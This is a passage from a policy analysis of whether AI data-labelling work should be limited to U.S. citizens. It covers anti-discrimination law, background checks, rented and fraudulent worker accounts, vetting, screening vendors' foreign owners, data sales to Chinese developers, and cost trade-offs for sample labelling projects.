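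A vendor with 5,000 employees, 50 of whom will see controlled images, should therefore complete Form I-9 for everyone and ask only the 50 for proof of status. The department's fact sheet recommends telling those workers why the company is asking and storing their proof of status separately from the I-9 records. Asking only the 50 also limits the damage from a breach like Mercor's, because the vendor holds proof of status for 50 people instead of 5,000.

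Job advertisements can break the law too. Also in 2023, the Justice Department penalised American CyberSystems, a staffing company, for inviting only citizens and permanent residents to apply for work with export-controlled material. That excluded refugees, whom the export rules treat as U.S. persons. A vendor could easily make the same mistake by copying the Pentagon's cloud rules, which don't list refugees, into an advertisement for other work.

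The ban also protects Americans against employers who prefer foreigners. In August 2026 OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million over allegations that they had favoured visa holders for fewer than ten jobs, partly by advertising them on the radio late at night. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* describes this as the thirteenth such settlement since 2025. Because officials are prioritising these cases, they may be slower to pursue a company that prefers citizens. But a refugee who is turned down for a job can still file a charge, and in cases of deliberate discrimination can go to an administrative judge if the department hasn't acted within 120 days.

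### Independent contractors

The ban covers hiring "for employment", so it probably doesn't protect genuine independent contractors, which would leave out many data workers. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that Outlier treats its workers as contractors and pays them by the task.

A worker who is called a contractor may still be an employee in law. Officials and courts look at how the work is organised, including who controls the hours and methods, who supplies the tools, and whether the person can work for others. A lawyer who grades a few memos whenever she likes is probably a contractor, while a labeller whom a vendor schedules, monitors and times to the minute has a better claim to be an employee.

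Section 1981, a law that dates from just after the Civil War, may also protect contractors, because it gives everyone in the United States an equal right to make contracts. Courts have disagreed about whether it stops private companies from rejecting non-citizens. The federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled in the 1980s that it does not. Congress later amended the law, and a federal appeals court in New York held in 1998 that it does. In 2024 the appeals court that covers California let a U.S. citizen use the law to sue Meta for allegedly preferring visa holders.

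If the New York view is right, a vendor that uses contractors to avoid the employment ban could be worse off. Section 1981 has no list of protected statuses, so even the engineer on a work visa might be able to sue. Section 1981 doesn't help a worker in Nairobi, because it protects only people within American jurisdiction.

### Background checks

Federal law also requires an employer to give an applicant notice in a separate document and get written permission before buying a background report on them. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give the applicant a copy so that they can point out mistakes, such as another person's criminal record.

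California, where many AI developers and vendors are based, also has the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which covers reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer must name the company doing the check, describe what it will look into, and offer the applicant a copy of the report. That company normally can't report convictions more than seven years old, unless a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to look further back. If the employer searches public records itself, it generally has to share what it finds with the applicant. An applicant can sue over violations for $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, though the $10,000 minimum doesn't apply in class actions.

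It is less clear how these laws apply to contractors, because the laws mainly govern checks for employment. A vendor that checks contractors would still be wise to follow the same rules, since the forms are a small burden and a contractor may later turn out to be an employee.

Checking only foreign-born applicants is legally risky. The Justice Department found that FM Talent, a staffing company, had withdrawn a job offer from a non-citizen because of unfounded suspicions based on his status. A vendor can avoid this risk by giving everyone on a sensitive project the same check.

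Background checks also reveal little about loyalty. They cover records under the name an applicant gives, mostly from places where the applicant has lived. A recent immigrant may have a clean American record only because it is short, and a check on someone using a stolen identity returns the victim's record.

### Rented accounts and false identities

A worker can get round a citizenship check by using an account that belongs to a citizen. The German research group AlgorithmWatch found people trading such accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. For its *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as a Spaniard with an identity to lend and a Romanian looking for someone to do his tasks. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in the Spaniard's name and said he had ten such accounts ready each day. Six Kenyans discussed working for the Romanian in return for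 40% of the earnings. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him half.

Differences in pay explain much of the trade in accounts. One seller advertised an account that earned $35 an hour. If the person doing the work kept 40%, they would get $14, far above ordinary data wages in Kenya, and the owner would get $21 without doing the work. A domestic-only rule would make the trade more attractive, because foreigners would have no lawful way to do the work. Kenya already has experienced workers looking for a way to return to it. Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, closed there in March 2024, and AlgorithmWatch suggests this may be why so many of the people it met were Kenyan.

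The investigation can't show how common the practice is, because the people the reporters met had reason to boast and some of the market was fraudulent. One seller took $100, demanded another $50 and never delivered the account. But Outlier seems to have a problem, since a Kenyan who managed a team complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier said that it verifies every contributor's identity and uses software to look for fraud, but wouldn't say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up did the work.

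For a developer worried about sabotage, the number of accounts one person controls may matter more than where that person lives. On a project with 300 accounts, a manager with 40 of them would control 13%. If three randomly chosen accounts judge each item, that manager could decide almost 5% of the results.

North Korea has used false identities on a much larger scale. Its government has skilled IT workers, often based in China or Russia, get remote jobs under other people's names, and it takes much of their pay. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 U.S. companies, where they earned over $17 million. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at her home, which made the workers appear to be in the United States.

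Ordinary vetting can miss workers who use false identities. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise online fraud, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a clean background check. He was a North Korean using a real American's identity and an altered photograph. The company discovered this only when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and said he had not accessed any of its data.

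The best-known cases involve IT jobs rather than labelling. Data work may be easier to enter, since a platform that recruits thousands of people can't interview each one several times. Data workers usually have much less access than engineers, but a red-teaming project or a guide to a developer's weaknesses could still interest a foreign government.

### Disguised locations and data quality

Most studies of disguised locations come from academics who run surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and want only American participants. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The Shape of and Solutions to the MTurk Quality Crisis*, examined 38 studies and found that people had been hiding their locations for years and that the practice had recently grown. These participants gave particularly poor answers, which could make an experiment's effect look weaker than it was.

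A platform can get better at keeping foreign workers out while its data gets worse. In *The Micro-Task Market for Lemons*, Ahler, Roush and Sood report three surveys they ran between 2018 and 2020. Over that period, the number of internet addresses that evaded the location limit or answered more than once fell by almost half, but joking or insincere answers more than tripled.

Neither study shows that foreign labellers do worse work. Someone who sneaks into a survey about American politics may know little about the subject and want to finish quickly, but those problems may not apply to a Kenyan whom a vendor hires openly and trains. Even people who rent accounts may have a reason to be careful, since one of AlgorithmWatch's contacts said that poor work got accounts suspended.

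### The complaints against Outlier

Stricter checks mean more surveillance of honest workers. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, each on behalf of a worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that Scale AI's privacy policy lets it and Persona, an identity-checking company, collect selfies, government documents and recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) objects that workers must accept invasive face checks to earn money.

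The complaints also describe as many as 19 trackers on workers' devices, some recording typing and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a French research group, found that it could reconstruct a video of a whole work session from one such record, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Other trackers belonged to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. Workers who asked what data Scale AI held about them say they got no answer.

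Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure correct payment. No regulator has ruled on the allegations. The technical evidence is narrow because DiPLab examined browser traffic from only 11 workers, according to *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT.

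Scale AI's explanation fits some of these tools better than others. A sudden change in how someone types might reveal that another person has taken over the account. But telling LinkedIn that a worker has opened a task does not confirm who she is. Recording whole sessions can weaken security, because if the recording shows the task, the company that stores it also has a copy of the client's unreleased material.

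Consent is a weak justification when refusal means losing the work, and European regulators are often sceptical of it for that reason. European law also gives extra protection to face data used to identify people. A vendor that hired only in the United States would mostly avoid those rules, but could still face state laws. Illinois, for example, requires a company to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue if it doesn't.

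### What each check can catch

A vendor can check the nationality of a few thousand workers by asking them for documents, whereas Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality when the government ordered it to. Knowing who uses a worker's account after the check is harder.

| Check | What it can show | How it fails | Cost | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents at sign-up | The account holder's status | Someone else does the work, or the identity is stolen | Low | Moderate, since stored copies can leak |
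| Repeated face scans | Whether the account holder was present for the scan | The holder hands over the work afterwards | Low per scan | High |
| Device and network signals | Whether the connection fits the claimed location | Skilled users disguise it, and honest travellers look suspicious | Low | Moderate or high, depending on what the vendor records |
| Supervised office | Who does the work, and where | The worker may still be dishonest | High | High at work, low at home |

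Small error rates matter when a vendor checks many people. Suppose 300 of 10,000 accounts are rented, and a check catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of honest workers. It would flag 270 rented accounts and 194 honest ones, so about 42% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest workers. If the vendor repeated the check every month and the errors were independent, an honest worker would have about a 22% chance of being wrongly flagged within a year. Many data workers lose their income while a platform investigates, so a vendor should have a person review each case before suspending anyone.

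Supervised offices are the most reliable option. They prevent an American from submitting work that someone else has done elsewhere, as Microsoft's digital escorts did. Supervision need not cost much. If a supervisor paid $30 an hour watches 15 labellers paid $15 an hour, supervision would add about $167,000 to the cost of a million comparisons, or 13% of the labellers' wages. Rent, equipment and security would add to that. The larger cost may be finding people willing to give up working from home.

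A vendor could require workers to come to an office only for secret or controlled material, and rely on documents and modest network checks for everything else. It has little reason to scan workers' faces every week for tasks such as ranking answers about French cooking. It could check the quality of the labels, regardless of who made them, by using test questions and comparing workers' answers.

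## Choosing between a domestic-only rule and narrower ones

Legislators might propose limiting data work to citizens to prevent spying, prevent sabotage or create domestic jobs, but a different rule would serve each aim better. The table compares eight options, which legislators can also combine.

| Rule | Threat it addresses | Whom it excludes needlessly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | Foreign loyalties | Green card holders, refugees and visa holders who pose no risk | Citizens who leak for money or live under a hostile government |
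| U.S. persons only, as the military export rules define them | Release of export-controlled information | Visa holders, when the task contains nothing controlled | Sabotage, and leaks by U.S. persons |
| Anyone located in the country | Misuse by people whom its courts and police can't reach | Citizens abroad, and honest workers in friendly countries | Rented accounts |
| Citizens of the country and its allies | Pressure from rival governments | Workers from countries with no formal alliance | Allied citizens who live in a rival country |
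| Everyone except people in countries of concern | Orders from those countries' governments | Honest workers there, when the task reveals nothing useful | Agents who work from somewhere else |
| Individual vetting | People with worrying ties or records | Immigrants with ordinary family ties, and short-term workers who aren't worth the cost of a check | Dishonest people with clean records |
| Limits on vendors' owners and customers | Rivals that control a vendor or buy its data | No workers, but some harmless investors and customers | Dishonest workers |
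| Technical controls, such as cropping images or having several people label each item | Leaks and sabotage by anyone | Nobody | Whatever a worker must see to do the task |

A rule that admits workers from allied countries needs a list of allies. The obvious one is the United States' list of "major non-NATO allies", which Kenya joined in 2024. The Philippines and Colombia were already on it, but India never has been. A rule that used this list could admit many of the workers that supporters of domestic labour want to replace, while excluding Indian doctors and engineers. Export law offers another starting point, since some licence exceptions already let companies share certain controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, as Just Security notes.

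The rule on countries of concern works better if it is based on where people live rather than their citizenship, because where they live determines which country's police can reach them. A company that rejected Chinese visa holders in California but accepted French ones would also risk a national-origin discrimination claim, unless a law required it to reject them.

### Vetting individuals

In July 2026 Khawam and Schnabel proposed in Just Security that AI developers vet foreign employees according to what each could access. Most would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Employees who query unreleased models, or test models for weapons and hacking abilities, would also have their foreign ties reviewed. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face vetting close to that for a security clearance, with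 a detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and questions about foreign influence and money troubles.

Data workers can't normally access the model weights, so nearly all of them would fall into the lightest category, but some red-teamers would need the review of foreign ties.

For that review, Khawam and Schnabel would borrow from section 126.18 of the ITAR, the military export rules. They say that under this section, nationality alone does not bar someone from military technology. An organisation can qualify either by relying on a clearance from the host government or by screening its employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass the technology on.

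Section 126.18 covers foreign organisations that already have approval to receive American military technology, so an American vendor couldn't use it to avoid a licence for an Indian labeller in Texas. The vendor could still ask the same questions, and the result would sometimes be the opposite of a citizens-only rule's. A Canadian who left China at six and has no ties there would probably pass, while an American who owns a factory near Shanghai and visits every month might not, if the vendor questioned citizens too.

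The test is harder to apply to people with families abroad. A Chinese graduate student who phones her parents every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If a vendor treated every such contact as disqualifying, almost no recent emigrant from China would pass, and the test would in effect become a nationality rule. To avoid that, someone has to judge whether a particular relationship creates a risk. A parent who works for a military laboratory is a greater concern than one who runs a restaurant, but the vendor may have no reliable way to find out what a worker's parents do.

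State privacy law is another obstacle to vetting. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that California's rules on background reports can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. This is because applicants can ask for a copy of the report, and he said "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared" with them.

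Government help with vetting could get round this problem. In early June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Just Security reports that it directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing the most advanced models, and that this can include help with personnel vetting. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the agencies keep any sensitive intelligence to themselves and tell the company only whether they recommend giving the person access. They also suggest that Congress could override state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive jobs.

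A recommendation without reasons would be convenient for the company but hard on workers. If an agency confused a worker with someone of the same name, the worker would lose the job without learning why and couldn't correct the mistake. Many data workers already complain of unexplained suspensions. Any vetting scheme of this kind should let rejected workers appeal to an official who can see the file.

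It's also unclear whether data vendors would get this help. The memorandum concerns companies with the most advanced models, and Khawam and Schnabel write about those companies' salaried staff. An agency that could vet 300 engineers for one developer might be unwilling to vet 10,000 Mercor contractors, many of whom would leave before it finished.

Cost matters most for these short-term workers. Suppose a review of foreign ties costs $200 a person:

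| Worker | Pay for the project | Cost of the check as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller, 20 hours at $15 | $300 | 67% |
| Labeller, 1,000 hours at $15 | $15,000 | 1.3% |
| Attorney, 20 hours at $400 | $8,000 | 2.5% |

Vetting adds little to the cost of employing expensive experts or people who stay, but a lot to the cost of employing someone who labels images over a weekend. A vendor could reduce the cost per project by keeping a pool of vetted workers and using them on several sensitive projects. It would have to offer them enough work to keep them, which would also give them more to lose by leaking.

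Some foreign workers would still need an export licence after passing. According to Khawam and Schnabel, each application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Chinese citizens are the hardest case because the State Department's policy is to refuse them licences for military technology. Khawam and Schnabel would exclude Chinese citizens who are not U.S. persons from tests designed to produce weapons information, but would not bar them from advanced models generally.

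### Screening vendors and their owners

A vendor sees far more than any of its workers, so a rival government might prefer to buy the vendor. Hovde's September 2025 white paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation is mainly about this danger. Hovde also worries that American developers could come to depend on vendors a rival controls, which might poison their data or refuse to sell them a kind of data they need. In the long run, a rival's vendors might dominate the world market, because the most successful vendors attract partnerships that bring them still more data.

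Hovde would require foreign investors in American data vendors to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury that reviews foreign stakes in American companies for security risks. Applying this to every vendor would require a change in the regulations. But Hovde thinks the government could probably announce that existing rules already cover vendors whose data trains models for national security or critical infrastructure, such as power stations.

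Officials would then consider how sensitive the vendor's data was, who its customers were, and whether the investor had links to a rival state. Hovde also wants them to look for patterns across deals. A small foreign stake in one company that labels medical scans may seem harmless on its own, but more worrying if investors from the same country have just bought into four others.

Hovde would regulate foreign suppliers through the Commerce Department's powers over information technology linked to foreign adversaries. The department could stop American developers from buying data from vendors under a rival's control, especially data for industrial production, critical infrastructure or national security. Vendors from most other countries could keep selling. Hovde considers foreign suppliers healthy for the market as long as they gain more from a reputation for good data than from obeying their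 governments, and the United States doesn't depend on any one of them for a critical kind of data.

Hovde wants to keep trade open partly for the sake of quality. If American developers could buy only American data, their models might develop "blind spots" about regions and subjects that competitors' models handle well. A domestic-only rule would make such gaps more likely.

Screening a vendor's owners leaves some gaps. Scale AI and Mercor were American companies when they exposed their clients' material, so a check on foreign investors would not have helped. It also would not stop Sapien, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, from sending work to China. Hovde points out that vendors have commercial reasons to set up in China, since the government there often offers them cheap loans and office space. A developer worried about work going to China needs to check where its vendor's workers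 are as well as who owns the vendor.

Screening investors would burden vendors, but no labeller would lose work because of their nationality. A start-up that needed money quickly, for example, might lose a harmless Canadian investor while officials considered the deal.

### American data for Chinese developers

A vendor could have only American owners and American workers and still sell their work to a rival. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend roughly $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. That averages about $83 million each, compared with the roughly $1 billion that a leading American developer was reportedly spending in 2025.

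The estimate is second-hand. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* says it came to Forbes from two entrepreneurs, who got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all kinds of data labelling and gives no separate figure for simulated workplaces.

Some individual sales are better documented. In November, ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible, to work for Chinese developers. The strength of its evidence varied, but EconoTimes reports that data ChinaTalk reviewed indicated Mercor had sold simulated software-engineering workplaces to Alibaba. AfterQuery, another of the nine, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, according to Roko's Basilisk. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve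 themselves.

Mercor's specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model, according to a guide the company published in September. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16% to 27%. The guide doesn't mention any purchase by Alibaba, but the result shows that fewer than 2,000 expert tasks can noticeably improve a Chinese model.

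By December, the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI had criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("AI billionaires fall out over Mercor"), a Russian-language summary of a Forbes story. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such clients but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Roko's Basilisk had reported a Chinese share of about 2% for the second quarter. Micro1 and Scale AI compete with Mercor, so their founders have a commercial interest in criticising it as well as a possible concern for security.

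Dagher argues in Lawfare that officials can stop these sales with existing law. He complains that Washington limits China's access to chips but ignores the companies that sell it data, the other main resource for training a model. An export rule already covers some of these sales. BIS (2025) warned in a May policy statement that U.S. persons may need a licence for any work that could help train an AI model for a company headquartered in China, if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

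An American accountant who writes exercises for a vendor usually doesn't know who the client is, but the vendor does. BIS says companies may not "self-blind", or avoid learning the facts to escape the rule. But a vendor that sells accounting exercises to Tencent would not need a licence under this rule if there were no sign of a military purpose. To stop every sale, officials would need some other power or a new regulation.

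A ban on sales would probably lead Chinese developers to give more of their business to Chinese vendors, which could help those vendors become the dominant suppliers Hovde fears. She did not propose a ban, but recommended that the Commerce Department learn more about vendors' foreign business and consider export controls on their most sophisticated software. She also thought some datasets might come to contain export-controlled know-how. Restrictions on those datasets would be the easiest to justify.

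A developer that wants to keep its data from competitors can negotiate stricter contracts without waiting for Congress. Forbes described standard datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, and ChinaTalk said vendors may adapt or reuse simulated workplaces. The developer can pay for exclusive rights, forbid the vendor to adapt the work for anyone else, and ask for an audit. These terms won't help if somebody steals the data. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* warns that the Mercor breach could weaken the advantage American developers get from specialised data.

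### Ranking general English answers

Suppose a developer needs a million comparisons of chatbot answers about travel, cooking and grammar. The best choice is to set no condition on nationality and spend the money on having several people judge each comparison. At $5 an hour, three judgements of every comparison cost $1.25 million, the same as one judgement of each by Americans at $15 an hour.

Overlapping labels are also safer than a citizens-only rule. In the earlier illustration, where 2% of workers would collude, hiring only citizens cut false results to 1%, while a majority vote of three workers from the wider pool cut them to about 0.1%. The developer should also choose the three workers from different countries.

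Rules about who does the work can serve purposes other than security. If most users are American, the developer should have people who know American culture judge matters of taste and local custom, whatever their citizenship. A legislator who mainly wants to create jobs could still require the work to be done in the country, but should not justify the extra cost on security grounds.

This choice could change if the questions came from real users' conversations. The developer would first have to remove names and other identifying details. If it couldn't do that reliably, it should keep the work within reach of the users' own courts, and the Justice Department's data rule might restrict sending the conversations to a country of concern.

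### Labelling footage of American streets

For street footage, the developer should crop or blur the images before anyone sees them. People in any country that isn't a country of concern can then label them.

For some tasks, such as following a pedestrian through a crowd, labellers need to see the whole scene. Workers in the United States should do these tasks, preferably in a supervised office. They need not be citizens, because the main danger is that someone misuses footage of a stranger, and American courts can punish a visa holder for that as easily as a citizen. The vendor can reduce the danger further by sending footage from Florida to labellers in Ohio, who are less likely to recognise anyone.

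Dividing the work this way costs much less than keeping it all at home. If 95% of the hours go abroad at $2 an hour and 5% stay in the United States at $15, the average wage is $2.65. Compared with sending everything abroad, that is about a third more, while keeping everything at home would cost seven and a half times as much.

The savings depend on how much of the footage is still useful after cropping. If models trained on cropped images missed too many pedestrians in a trial, most of the work would have to stay in the country, and the company would have to pay far more or label less.

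### Labelling answers about weapons

A developer might also need people to read a model's answers about missile guidance and mark which ones would help an attacker. The best choice for this work is U.S. persons who work in the United States and have passed a review of their foreign ties. An answer can be export-controlled even though a model wrote it, so the developer can't assume that a foreign person may read it.

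The project also needs a technology control plan. In other industries, companies record who has opened which files. Khawam and Schnabel argue that AI developers should record users' prompts and the model's outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains.

A citizens-only rule would exclude green card holders whom the export rules allow to do this work. They and citizens can go through the same review. If 30 specialists each worked 100 hours at $90 an hour, they would earn $270,000, and even a thorough review at $1,000 a person would add only $30,000, or 11%. If judging the answers required classified knowledge, as it can for nuclear weapons, the specialists would need security clearances instead of this review.

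This choice depends on whether labellers have to read answers as well as questions. A developer that only wants a filter to recognise questions about weapons could show labellers only the questions. Most of these reveal nothing new to an attacker, so workers in Nairobi could label them after someone with the right training had removed the exceptions.
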